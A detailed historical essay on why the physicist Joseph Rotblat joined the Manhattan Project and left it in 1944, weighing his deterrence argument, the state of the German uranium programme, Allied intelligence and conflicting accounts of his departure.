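# Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project: the history and its use in AI debates

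## Why Rotblat worked on the bomb, 1939–1944

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme led by the United States with Britain and Canada that built the first atomic bombs. He left in December 1944, after hearing that Germany was not building a bomb, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. People still cite him, lately in debates about artificial intelligence, as the scientist who left the project when his reason for joining no longer applied.

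### Fission and the chain reaction

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found that they had made barium, an element little more than half as heavy. In February, Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that the neutron had split the uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. Each split releases about 200 million electron volts (MeV), tens of millions of times the energy an atom releases in a chemical explosion.

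A single fission is far too small to notice, so the important question was whether the breaking nucleus also released neutrons, each of which might break another nucleus. Several laboratories looked for these neutrons at the same time, including the Radiological Laboratory in Warsaw, where Rotblat worked. By luck, he was already using uranium. Many of his experiments used gold borrowed from the Bank of Poland, which had to go back to the vault every evening. According to Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, the commuting had driven him to use uranium, another heavy element, instead. Within a week he found that fission yields more neutrons than it uses up. His paper came out in *Nature* on 20 May 1939, two months after Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski in Paris had published on the same subject (University of Warsaw, 2024).

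Whether a chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At *k* = 1 it sustains itself, a point physicists call criticality. Above 1 it grows, and after *n* generations one fission has become *kⁿ*. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation contains 2⁸⁰ fissions, roughly 10²⁴, which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If the neutrons aren't slowed after fission releases them, each generation takes only about a hundredth of a microsecond, so all eighty pass in less than a microsecond and release their energy in an enormous explosion.

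In early 1939, the known physics allowed for a bomb, but nobody knew whether a real lump of uranium could reach such a *k*. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and uranium nuclei absorb others without splitting.

### The argument for building one

Rotblat realized in early 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He dated the realization to February in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, but to March in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In both interviews he said he first tried to put the idea out of his mind, because he felt that a pure scientist should have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

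Rotblat came back to the idea of a bomb because German scientists might be thinking of it too. Much of the work that led to fission was German, and Rotblat, who lived in Poland, expected Germany to invade. In April he moved to Liverpool for a year to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and to learn to run a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles, so that he could later build one in Warsaw. Around this time he also read an article in the German journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* that, as he remembered it, ended by mentioning military uses. This was probably the physicist Siegfried Flügge's review of nuclear energy, published in June.

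That article was the closest he had to evidence of German intentions. Beyond that, he was inferring from his own case. In *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (Times Higher Education, 1996), he wrote that once British calculations had shown that a bomb was feasible, "it was natural to assume" that German scientists had reached the same conclusion.

So he had a dilemma, and he told the National Security Archive that he fought with it all summer. Working on a bomb went against the ideals of science. But those ideals would not survive a Nazi victory either. The way through that he found was deterrence: preventing an enemy from using a weapon by being able to retaliate in kind. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

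1. A uranium bomb may be possible, and German physicists can see this and may build one.
2. If Hitler has the bomb and the Allies do not, he will win the war.
3. The only thing that would stop him using it is the threat of retaliation with the same weapon.
4. The Allies can make that threat only if they have a bomb themselves.

Therefore scientists on the Allied side should build a bomb, in order that nobody uses one.

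Without the first premise, the other three give no reason to build a bomb. But the argument does not require a German bomb to be likely, because with a Nazi victory as the alternative, a modest chance was enough. Doubt about the Germans would therefore not have removed Rotblat's reason to work on the bomb, but good evidence that they would not get one would have. Although Germany's wartime uranium project never produced a bomb, Rotblat had no way of knowing that in 1939. The conclusion also covers only owning a bomb as a threat against a Germany that might have one too, not dropping it on a country that has none.

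Rotblat later came to see the third premise as the weak point. In a later text published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he called the idea a fallacy because it might have worked on a rational leader, and Hitler was not one. He was convinced, though he admitted he could not prove it, that if Hitler had had a bomb, his last order from the Berlin bunker would have been to drop it on London. If he was right, an Allied bomb would have given no protection in the case for which Rotblat wanted it. This serious objection came too late to affect what he did in 1939.

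By his own account, Rotblat had a rationale for working on the bomb but was still not convinced that he, personally, should do it. In August 1939 he travelled to Poland with his rough calculations to consult Ludwik Wertenstein, who directed the Warsaw laboratory and had taught him physics. The idea of such a weapon was new to Wertenstein, who could find nothing scientifically wrong with it. On the moral question, he said that he would never do this kind of work himself, but that he would not try to influence Rotblat, who had to follow his own conscience. Rotblat's first full public account of these events is his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons* reprints the passage on Wertenstein's answer.

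Wertenstein had seen the same calculations as Rotblat and was more exposed to the German threat than anyone in Liverpool, but he still refused to work on a bomb himself. His reply shows that someone could accept that a bomb was possible, and fear the Germans, without concluding that he must help build it. Rotblat told Sherwin that some of his ideas about the responsibility of scientists came from Wertenstein, and that he regretted asking him because the question put a burden on somebody else.

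Rotblat had also made the journey to fetch his wife, Tola, but she was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought her unfit to travel. He went back alone, and the war prevented her from leaving Poland. She died in the Bełżec death camp, probably in 1942. Rotblat did not learn of her death until 1945, so while he worked on the bomb he did not know whether she was alive.

War broke out two days after Rotblat reached Liverpool. He hitchhiked to the Polish embassy to see whether he could get home and be of use, but found such chaos there that the staff asked him for advice. Poland fell within weeks. In the 1985 essay, he recalled that nobody could still believe the stories that Hitler's tanks were painted cardboard, and wrote that his "scruples were finally overcome."

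The fall of Poland changed Rotblat's view of the second premise. He now believed that Germany could beat everyone, and he half expected Britain to make peace and leave Hitler supreme. The defeat did not make a German bomb any more feasible, but he was now ready to act on an argument he had accepted in the abstract for months.

Nearly all of this rests on what Rotblat said in his late seventies and after. The letters from the time that Finney and other biographers quote discuss his ability as a physicist but not his motives. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, considers the 1985 essay too simple about how Rotblat left the project, which is some reason to be careful with his account of joining it. But others were at least reasoning the same way at the time. In the spring of 1940, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a secret memorandum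 on how to make a uranium bomb, in which they argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be a counter-threat with a similar weapon.

### Liverpool and the British project

Chadwick was abroad when the war began, so Rotblat had to wait to speak with him. Finney places the conversation late in November 1939. Rotblat's main point was that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Slow neutrons are better at splitting some uranium nuclei, which is useful in a reactor, but they lengthen the time between generations of fissions, so the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. Rotblat told the Boston broadcaster GBH in 1986 that a slow-neutron bomb would be no different from an ordinary chemical explosion.

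Chadwick said little, and Rotblat left discouraged. A few days later Chadwick came to him to discuss experiments. On 5 December Chadwick wrote to Edward Appleton, head of the government's research department, that he had "a Polish research man who is very quick".

Rotblat believed for the rest of his life that he had started the British work, and he told Sherwin this was one reason he felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited by others. He was partly right. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) describes theoretical research on an explosive chain reaction at British universities soon after the discovery of fission, but the results were discouraging and the effort was reduced once the war came. Finney cannot tell whether Rotblat gave Chadwick the idea of fast neutrons or Chadwick already had it. Rotblat can fairly claim that he proposed experiments in Liverpool, without knowing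 of any other project, when official interest was low.

With two assistants and the cyclotron, he began measuring the quantities that determine whether *k* can exceed 1 with fast neutrons: how much energy fission neutrons carry, how likely a fast neutron is to split another nucleus, and how often uranium absorbs one without splitting. He also worried about inelastic scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus and loses energy. His first paper in nuclear physics had demonstrated this effect, and if it happened too readily in uranium, the neutrons would slow down and the explosion would fizzle.

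The Frisch–Peierls memorandum changed the outlook in 1940 by showing that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium if the rare light isotope, uranium-235, was separated out first. The government set up a group of scientists, code-named the Maud Committee, to investigate, and Frisch moved to Liverpool to work with Rotblat. The team finished its measurements by the middle of 1941, and in July Chadwick wrote most of the committee's report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible.

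Building the bomb would also take a huge industrial effort, and Rotblat said this was why the British decided to join the Americans. The finding supported the deterrence argument by confirming that the physics would work for Germany as well. But it also weakened the argument, because a plant too large for Britain to build in wartime would strain Germany too. Rotblat said he fully appreciated this only in 1944, when he saw the American effort from the inside.

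### A Polish citizen at Los Alamos

In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on nuclear cooperation, and Chadwick began to assemble the British Mission, the scientists Britain sent to the Manhattan Project. A policeman called at Rotblat's lodgings to process his naturalisation papers, and Rotblat told him he had never applied for any. Chadwick then explained that the Americans would accept only British subjects, because they trusted British intelligence to vet people before they became citizens. Frisch, a refugee from Austria, became British almost overnight so that he could go.

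Rotblat refused. He told Sherwin that he liked England but intended to go home after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* adds that he felt a duty to rebuild Polish science. The others sailed without him. Two weeks later Chadwick cabled him to pack, because General Leslie Groves, the American officer in charge of the project, had agreed to make an exception. Rotblat took all his belongings, since he planned to return to Poland directly from the United States. Security officers later took considerable interest in his determination to return to a country that the Red Army was about to occupy.

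Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory where the bombs were designed, in January 1944. He lived with the Chadwicks and worked in Robert Wilson's cyclotron group, where an accident exposed him to enough radiation to make him ill for days. He also sat on the laboratory's coordinating council, which was normally for section heads, so he heard regular reports on the bomb's overall progress.

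His main experiment there, with the physicist Martin Deutsch, measured the gamma rays (in effect, very energetic X-rays) that a uranium nucleus gives off as it splits. Only a few per cent of the gamma rays reaching the detector came from fission, and the rest came from the apparatus and the neutron source. To pick out the fission rays, Deutsch and Rotblat placed about 30 milligrams of uranium-235 in a chamber that gave an electrical pulse at every fission, put a Geiger counter in the middle of it, and counted a gamma ray only if both instruments fired within a few microseconds of each other. In one run they recorded 38,976 fissions and 335 such coincidences, of which they estimated 12 were chance, leaving about eight detected gamma rays per thousand fissions. Using the counter's known efficiency at different energies, Deutsch and Rotblat (1944) calculated that each fission released 5.1 MeV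 of gamma rays, give or take 0.3, in rays averaging about 1 MeV each.

Rotblat's work on fission gamma rays was far from weapon design, but it was not pure research either. His report *Investigation of Fission Gamma Rays*, dated 13 November 1944, weeks before he left, gives two motives for the work. One was to understand fission better, and the other was the possible use of the rays in experiments to test "the gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb.

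## The German bomb programme and what the Allies knew of it, 1939–1945

Germany certainly had a nuclear programme, and its physicists were still trying to build a reactor when Rotblat finished his gamma-ray report in November 1944. Historians still argue over how hard they tried to build a bomb, and whether they had a chance of getting one depends mostly on the year. People who retell Rotblat's story tend to merge the claims that Germany had no programme, that it made no serious effort to build a bomb, and that it had no chance of getting one.

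### What Germany did

In April 1939, four months after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, the Reich Research Council and the Army Ordnance Office each brought physicists together to look into it. The army took control when war broke out. Historians call the work that followed the German uranium project. It was split among several groups, and its leading figure was the theoretical physicist Werner Heisenberg.

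In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the order came to stop research that would not yield results in time to be used in the war. The army handed the project back to the Research Council early in 1942. That June, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), the armaments minister Albert Speer became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile and started the V-2 rocket programme instead. The rocket cost about two billion marks, compared with an estimated ten million for the uranium project. The physicists still kept building experimental reactors until April 1945.

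Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree about the scientists. Their best evidence is a review that the Army Ordnance Office prepared in February 1942. Its introduction and conclusion praise element 94, now called plutonium, as a possible explosive, but the technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports, contain no work on it or on the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons. Nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for deciding to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme.

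In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016), the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein points out that German Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about right. He thinks the Germans understood what a bomb was and judged it not worth the risk and expense. He also notes that very few historians believe the later suggestion that Heisenberg's group held back on purpose. On either account, nobody in Germany was making a bomb in 1944.

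### Heisenberg's last reactor

The final German reactor experiment, B8, was in the village of Haigerloch in April 1945. Heisenberg's team hung 664 five-centimetre cubes of natural uranium on chains in a tank of heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen. This kind of reactor needs slow neutrons, and heavy water slows them without absorbing many. Graphite around the tank reflected some of the escaping neutrons back. The reactor did not reach criticality. Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough, but nobody could check this properly for decades.

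Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, worked out what the reactor was made of. Only 14 of the roughly 1,100 German uranium cubes have a known location today. The team measured the density of one, which was slightly lower than that of solid uranium metal, and used gamma rays from another to confirm that the uranium was unenriched. For the heavy water they used a 1947 American measurement of captured samples, which put its purity at 96.8 per cent. The graphite was harder to assess. They traced it through wartime records to the firm Siemens-Plania and estimated that it contained 3.4 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. That figure is inferred from the ash of burnt samples, and burning can drive off some boron.

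They then simulated the reactor with a standard computer code that follows large numbers of individual neutrons. The simulation gave 6.5 times as many slow neutrons in the surrounding graphite and water with the uranium and heavy water in place as with the tank empty. Heisenberg's team had measured a ratio of 6.7 in 1945, with an uncertainty of about 1.75 either way, so that agreement alone would not prove much. But the simulation also gave *k* = 1.116 for an infinitely large reactor of the same composition, close to the 1.11 that Heisenberg's colleague Karl Wirtz had derived from the wartime data.

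The Haigerloch reactor, at its real size, had a *k* of 0.94, below 1 because about 16 per cent of the neutrons leaked out. In an infinite reactor, which would lose none, the same mixture could exceed 1.

With a multiplication factor of 0.94, a chain reaction dies out on its own. A thousand neutrons become 940 in the next generation, 884 in the one after that, about 540 after ten generations (1,000 × 0.94¹⁰) and two after a hundred. The reaction at Haigerloch continued only because a separate source in the middle of the tank kept supplying neutrons.

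The way to lose fewer neutrons is to build a bigger reactor, which has less surface for its volume. Park and colleagues ran 1,222 versions to find out how much bigger:

| | Uranium (kg) | Heavy water (kg) | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| B8 as built | 1,538 | 1,549 | 0.94 |
| Germany's whole estimated stock | 2,572 | 1,890 | 0.96 |
| Critical, with the least uranium | 2,994 | 3,772 | 1.00 |
| Critical, with the best proportions | 3,111 | 3,453 | 1.00 |
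| Critical, with the least heavy water | 4,113 | 3,281 | 1.00 |

To reach criticality, B8 would have needed about twice its uranium and 2.2 times its heavy water, even in the best proportions. That is 1.2 times all the uranium and 1.8 times all the heavy water Germany is thought to have had. Heisenberg was wrong about the uranium in particular, because adding cubes to the same amount of heavy water would not have helped. These figures can be checked against Chicago Pile 3, an American heavy-water reactor that reached criticality in 1944 and used about 2.5 tonnes of uranium and 3.8 tonnes of heavy water.

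Park and colleagues found that Germany could not have built a working graphite reactor of any size with the graphite and uranium it had. Some historians have argued that the Germans should have used graphite instead of heavy water, as the Americans did in their first reactor. But German firms made graphite from coal, which contains more boron than the petroleum coke the Americans used, and the British blockade had cut off American coke in January 1940. Even in the United States, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard gave up on graphite in early 1941, until someone found an unusually clean coke from Pennsylvania later that year.

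Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a working reactor during the war. This is convincing for the materials Germany had, but the Allies caused part of the heavy-water shortage. The only large source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos blew up its heavy-water cells in February 1943, American bombers hit it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. *The Principal Uncertainty*, Vincent Houghton's 2013 dissertation on American atomic intelligence, gives the plant's estimated output as 120 kilograms a month. At that rate, another 17 months of production would have added about two tonnes, enough in principle to make up the shortfall in heavy water, though not in uranium.

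### From a reactor to a bomb

A working reactor at Haigerloch would still have left Germany far from a bomb. It would have run on unenriched uranium and the slow neutrons that Rotblat had ruled out for a bomb in 1939. Its military value would have been in producing plutonium, which forms when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs neutrons.

A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, according to Popp and colleagues. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor would make that in 80 days, but Chicago Pile 3 ran at 0.3 megawatts and would have needed more than 70 years. A reactor big enough to be useful would also have needed far more uranium. Germany made about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war, while the Americans loaded 100 tonnes into their 4-megawatt pilot reactor in Tennessee. The Germans would then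 have had to separate the plutonium from dangerously radioactive fuel by remote control, probably in caverns because of the bombing. They would also have had to learn to shape a metal no German had ever seen, and to set it off by implosion, squeezing it with explosives timed to about a microsecond.

The other route was to enrich uranium, which Popp and colleagues consider completely out of Germany's reach. One German method failed in 1941 and another, the centrifuge, never got past experiments. They think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a large, well-organized project by about mid-1940 and everything had gone well, but they consider this very unlikely. So "no chance" fairly describes Germany's position by 1944 but is too strong for 1940, and Rotblat had decided to work on the bomb in late 1939.

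### What the Allies knew

British scientists began watching their German counterparts in the spring of 1940. They listed the physicists Germany would need to build a bomb and followed their work in German journals and university course lists, obtained through neutral countries. Rudolf Peierls found that most of them were teaching and publishing as usual, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs went through the latest journals and again found little to alarm them.

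Other evidence was worrying. Germany had captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide in Belgium and was pushing for more heavy water from Norway. According to Houghton, the British never found a link between the scientists, the materials and the huge industrial plant a bomb would require. They kept looking until the end of the war.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes a much stronger claim, that Churchill's government knew there would be no German bomb well over a year before it told the Americans at the end of 1943. Its evidence is that decoded German messages mentioned rockets, submarines and jets but nothing atomic. This gave the British good reason to be less afraid, but it could not prove that there was no bomb project. The British also sent commandos against the Norwegian plant in November 1942 and February 1943, which is hard to understand if they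 already knew that Germany would not build a bomb.

The Americans were slower to be reassured. General Groves took over atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943 and sent officers to London the following January to work with the British. His people knew that German scientists were openly publishing on subjects American censors had banned, such as isotope separation. According to Houghton, they took this for a trick to make the Allies think Germany had lost interest. On 4 March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves's intelligence officer about one such paper. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. He also worried that they might find a way to separate uranium in a "kitchen sink", which would leave no giant factory to look for.

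Better evidence came from the Alsos Mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe to find out how far German nuclear work had got. Papers captured in France and the Netherlands pointed to the university at Strasbourg. French troops took the city in November 1944, and the Alsos team found several German physicists there disguised as medics, according to Big Think. They would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of papers there, according to HistoryNet. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that Goudsmit concluded that month that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. The mission finally confirmed this only in 1945, when it captured Heisenberg's reactor and the scientists.

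In a comment on Wellerstein's 2012 blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves was convinced by late November or early December 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb. Norris added that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working, though Goudsmit probably told some of them. Martin Sherwin, a historian of the project, believed that Los Alamos did not hear until much later.

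### What Chadwick told Rotblat

In his 1989 interview with Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat said that Chadwick visited Los Alamos in October 1944 and told him that intelligence now showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Sherwin objected that this was before the Alsos evidence and asked whether he was sure of the date. "Of course I am sure," Rotblat answered, saying he could not forget it because the conversation had made him decide to leave. He said that Alsos had supplied direct evidence, but that "intelligence had something before."

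Chadwick quite possibly said something of the kind in October. He headed the British Mission from Washington, and his papers contain an earlier assessment by Fuchs of German work on isotope separation. He had also passed intelligence to Rotblat on an earlier visit, when he told him about strange German constructions on the French and Belgian coasts. Some people feared these were for firing radioactive material at London, and Chadwick asked Rotblat whether that could work. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of the material.

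It is harder to believe that anyone could have been certain in October. The British had been fairly reassured for years, and Chadwick may have passed on a judgement that Rotblat remembered as a fact. Rotblat may also have remembered the conversation as a month or so earlier than it was, since late November would fit the Strasbourg papers. His other accounts don't settle the date. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, he wrote that it became evident "toward the end of 1944" that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but he named no month or source. A reader who replied to Norris below Wellerstein's post quoted two later accounts. In a 1996 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat named Chadwick and an intelligence report, placed the conversation in late 1944, and said he asked to leave a few days later. In 1998 he told the National Security Archive that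 he had learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up long before, but he did not say from whom. All three accounts are compatible with October, but he named the month only in the 1989 interview.

By then Rotblat had half concluded, from the scale of the American effort, that there would be no German bomb. He said in 1998 that he had seen this as soon as he reached Los Alamos, because the Americans were still far from finished even though their industry had not been bombed.

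This reasoning was sound for enriched uranium. By the end of the war the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were using almost 1 per cent of all American electricity, and Germany generated less than a third as much power as the United States. But plutonium was far cheaper. Popp and colleagues estimate that the American plutonium works cost the equivalent of half the V-2 programme, which Germany did pay for. Rotblat himself recognised that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, and under his deterrence argument that was reason enough to keep working. He could tell from the size of Los Alamos how hard a bomb was to build, but until Chadwick's visit he had no word on whether the Germans were trying.

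## How and why Rotblat left Los Alamos, 1944

Rotblat's simple account in the 1985 essay was that he had joined the project to deter a German bomb and left when he learned, late in 1944, that there would not be one. He had not been eager to write the essay. In a 1989 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told Sherwin that he had asked a favour of John Holdren, who was on the *Bulletin*'s board of editors, and that Holdren agreed on condition that Rotblat write the article. Rotblat also included a warning, quoted by Wellerstein, that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant."

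Rotblat's biographer, Brown, thinks these elements included Rotblat's wife and family in occupied Poland and his refusal to take British citizenship. Rotblat was also writing forty years after the events, mostly about private conversations, so his dates and quotations need checking against other surviving evidence.

### The dinner with Groves

Rotblat wrote that he had "a disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos. General Groves came to dinner and said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way for the invasion of Poland. But thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Allies prepared to land in France, and he felt Groves was betraying an ally. He told Sherwin that he was too stunned to answer, and that Chadwick, who never said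 much, let the conversation move on.

The month is plausible. In his comments below Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris reported that Groves visited Los Alamos on 1–3 March and again on 25–29 March, and he thought the second visit was the more likely one. Groves's appointment book also records that Rotblat came to his Washington office at 8.30 a.m. on 25 February, with the official who processed members of the British Mission. So Rotblat almost certainly did not start at Los Alamos in January, although he told Sherwin that he did and the museum's profile of him repeats the claim. He was wrong by at least a month about when he arrived, which is a reason to be cautious about other dates he felt sure of.

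Rotblat's wording of Groves's remark also changed. In his 1985 version, subduing the Soviets was "the real purpose", though he said he could not vouch for the exact words. In 1989 he quoted Groves as saying that "one purpose of this project is to subdue the Russians." In 1994 he told Spencer, in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, that it was the "true" purpose. If it was one purpose among several, Groves was thinking ahead to the post-war world, as generals do, but if it was the real purpose, the German threat was a pretext. Over forty years, Rotblat could easily have slid from remembering "one purpose" to remembering "the real purpose".

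Groves certainly held views of this kind later. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that from about two weeks after he took charge, there was never "any illusion on my part but that Russia was our enemy". But at the height of the Cold War he had every reason to say he had been vigilant from the start, so his testimony is weaker support than it looks. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's military committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. Byers also quotes Groves's note of a conversation in March 1945, which records agreement that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". Neither of these wartime documents concerns the Soviets, but they make clear that the people in charge, unlike Rotblat, did not think the bomb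 was only for deterring Germany.

The historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether Rotblat remembered the dinner accurately. Brown suggested that Groves might have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty. This would make some sense, since Groves had just admitted Rotblat, a Polish citizen, as a special exception and might have wanted to see how he reacted to hostile talk about Russia. Bernstein replied that he could not dismiss the idea but was not prepared to embrace it. His caution seems right, since there is no direct evidence for it. Wellerstein finds the remark believable but a little "too perfect". Groves and Chadwick had both died by 1985, and the only colleague Rotblat thought he might have told at the time was Martin Deutsch, his partner in the gamma-ray experiment. Groves probably did say something like it, and "one purpose" is the safer version of the remark.

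Whatever Groves said, it did not make Rotblat leave. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. Rotblat agreed. In emails near the end of his life to a writer for The New York Review of Books, he said that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany decided him. This fits his deterrence argument, by which the Allies needed a bomb as long as Hitler might get one, whatever Groves hoped to do with it afterwards. But after March, Rotblat was no longer confident that the bomb would only ever be a deterrent.

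### Bohr's warnings

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a consultant to the project, gave Rotblat a second reason to worry about what would come after the war. Rotblat had a radio that could pick up the BBC, and Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the news, sometimes staying to talk. Bohr expected a nuclear arms race between East and West, and thought the way to prevent it was to tell the Russians about the bomb and invite them to join in controlling it. Rotblat told Spencer that these talks took place in May and June 1944. He had thought only about Germany until then, and he called the talks an eye-opener.

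There is much better evidence for Bohr's views than for the dinner. Bohr took the same proposal to Roosevelt, who listened sympathetically, and to Churchill, who angrily rejected it. Byers recounts that the two leaders signed a memorandum turning it down in September 1944. But Bohr also talked to other people at Los Alamos, and they stayed. Rotblat told Sherwin that Bohr was "just part of the story".

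### Resignation or removal

According to Rotblat, Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat soon asked to leave. Chadwick objected that Rotblat's departure would cause a great deal of unpleasantness with the Americans, but he eventually gave in.

Brown has argued that Rotblat was partly forced out. Wellerstein heard him make the case in 2012, the year Brown published his biography of Rotblat, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience*. In Brown's account, Groves had allowed some French scientists to work on the project in Canada, at British insistence. Once the Allies had driven the Germans out of France, these scientists wanted to go back to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot, by then a known Communist. Groves feared that they would take secrets with them, and the British and American governments quarrelled over it. Chadwick could simplify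 his own position by removing everyone who was not British from the British Mission, including Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen.

The argument depends heavily on dates. Wellerstein added in a footnote that the French problem surfaced in December 1944, the month Rotblat left. If Rotblat asked to go in October, the quarrel cannot be why he asked, though it could explain why Chadwick stopped objecting. But the October date comes from Rotblat, who misdated his arrival. If Chadwick brought the news in late November, when the Alsos Mission was reading the Strasbourg papers, Rotblat's request and the French quarrel came within a few weeks of each other. In that case, Chadwick might have welcomed a resignation he would otherwise have had to ask for.

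Chadwick also had work for Rotblat in England. Brown quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, because Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons than anyone then in the country and had "a mass of information" about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Chadwick wanted him to revive the Liverpool department and organize the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. This was an odd job for someone who had just broken with the project on principle, which suggests that Chadwick, at least, was treating the departure as a transfer.

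Rotblat may also have had more ordinary reasons to leave. Brian Cathcart wrote in his obituary for *The Independent*, reprinted in *November 4th, 1908 to August 31st, 2005* (2008), that Rotblat sometimes complained of having nothing to do at Los Alamos and badly wanted to look for his wife, Tola, and the rest of his family. Her last letter was dated December 1939. He had also finished his main experiment by mid-November, so it was a convenient time to stop.

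None of this rules out the moral reason. Rotblat could have decided to leave on principle even if his boss had other reasons to let him leave. Brown himself reached roughly this conclusion, writing in 2025 that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than the essay made them, "but no less noble".

Brown's 2025 article, Wellerstein's post and the obituaries don't quote any letter or memorandum from 1944 in which Rotblat explained why he left. This is only weak evidence against his account, because he said that the security officers forbade him to give his real reason and that he and Chadwick agreed on a different one. An official document saying that he left because of his wife would therefore fit his account as well as a sceptic's. Only a private document, such as a letter to Chadwick, could settle the question. Until one is found, the evidence for his motive is his own testimony from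 the 1980s onwards, which is consistent about the German bomb but vague or unreliable about dates.

### The spy dossier

Because Rotblat belonged to the British Mission, he did not need Oppenheimer's permission to leave, but he did need clearance from Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos. When Chadwick raised the matter, de Silva showed him a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. Agents had followed Rotblat for months. They believed that he planned to return to England, fly from there to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had learned to fly in America, which probably added to their suspicion. They also alleged that he had left a blank cheque with a contact in Santa Fe to fund a communist cell.

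Rotblat called the file a "load of rubbish" with "a grain of truth". He had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History identifies as Elspeth Bobbs. He told Sherwin that she was in distress, that he was trying to help her, and that he had told Chadwick about every visit. The visits still broke the security rules. The agents had recorded when and where the incriminating conversations supposedly took place, so he could use diaries and witnesses to show that some of them were impossible. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless.

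Rotblat thought the agents had made most of it up, but Cathcart attributes the story to gossip. Rotblat had apparently told Bobbs, an Englishwoman who had come to New Mexico for hearing treatment, more about his work than he should have. She talked about him to a friend, who embroidered the story and convinced the security men. When the FBI traced Bobbs to California in 1950, she flatly denied the espionage story. Rotblat had left the cheque to pay for goods unavailable in wartime Britain, and nobody had ever cashed it.

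The Americans do not seem to have wanted Rotblat to leave, so the dossier is probably not further evidence that he was forced out. According to the summary of GBH Openvault's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986*, they nearly blocked his departure. This was reasonable from their point of view, since a suspected spy could do less harm at a guarded site in New Mexico than in Europe. If anyone pushed Rotblat to leave, it was more likely Chadwick.

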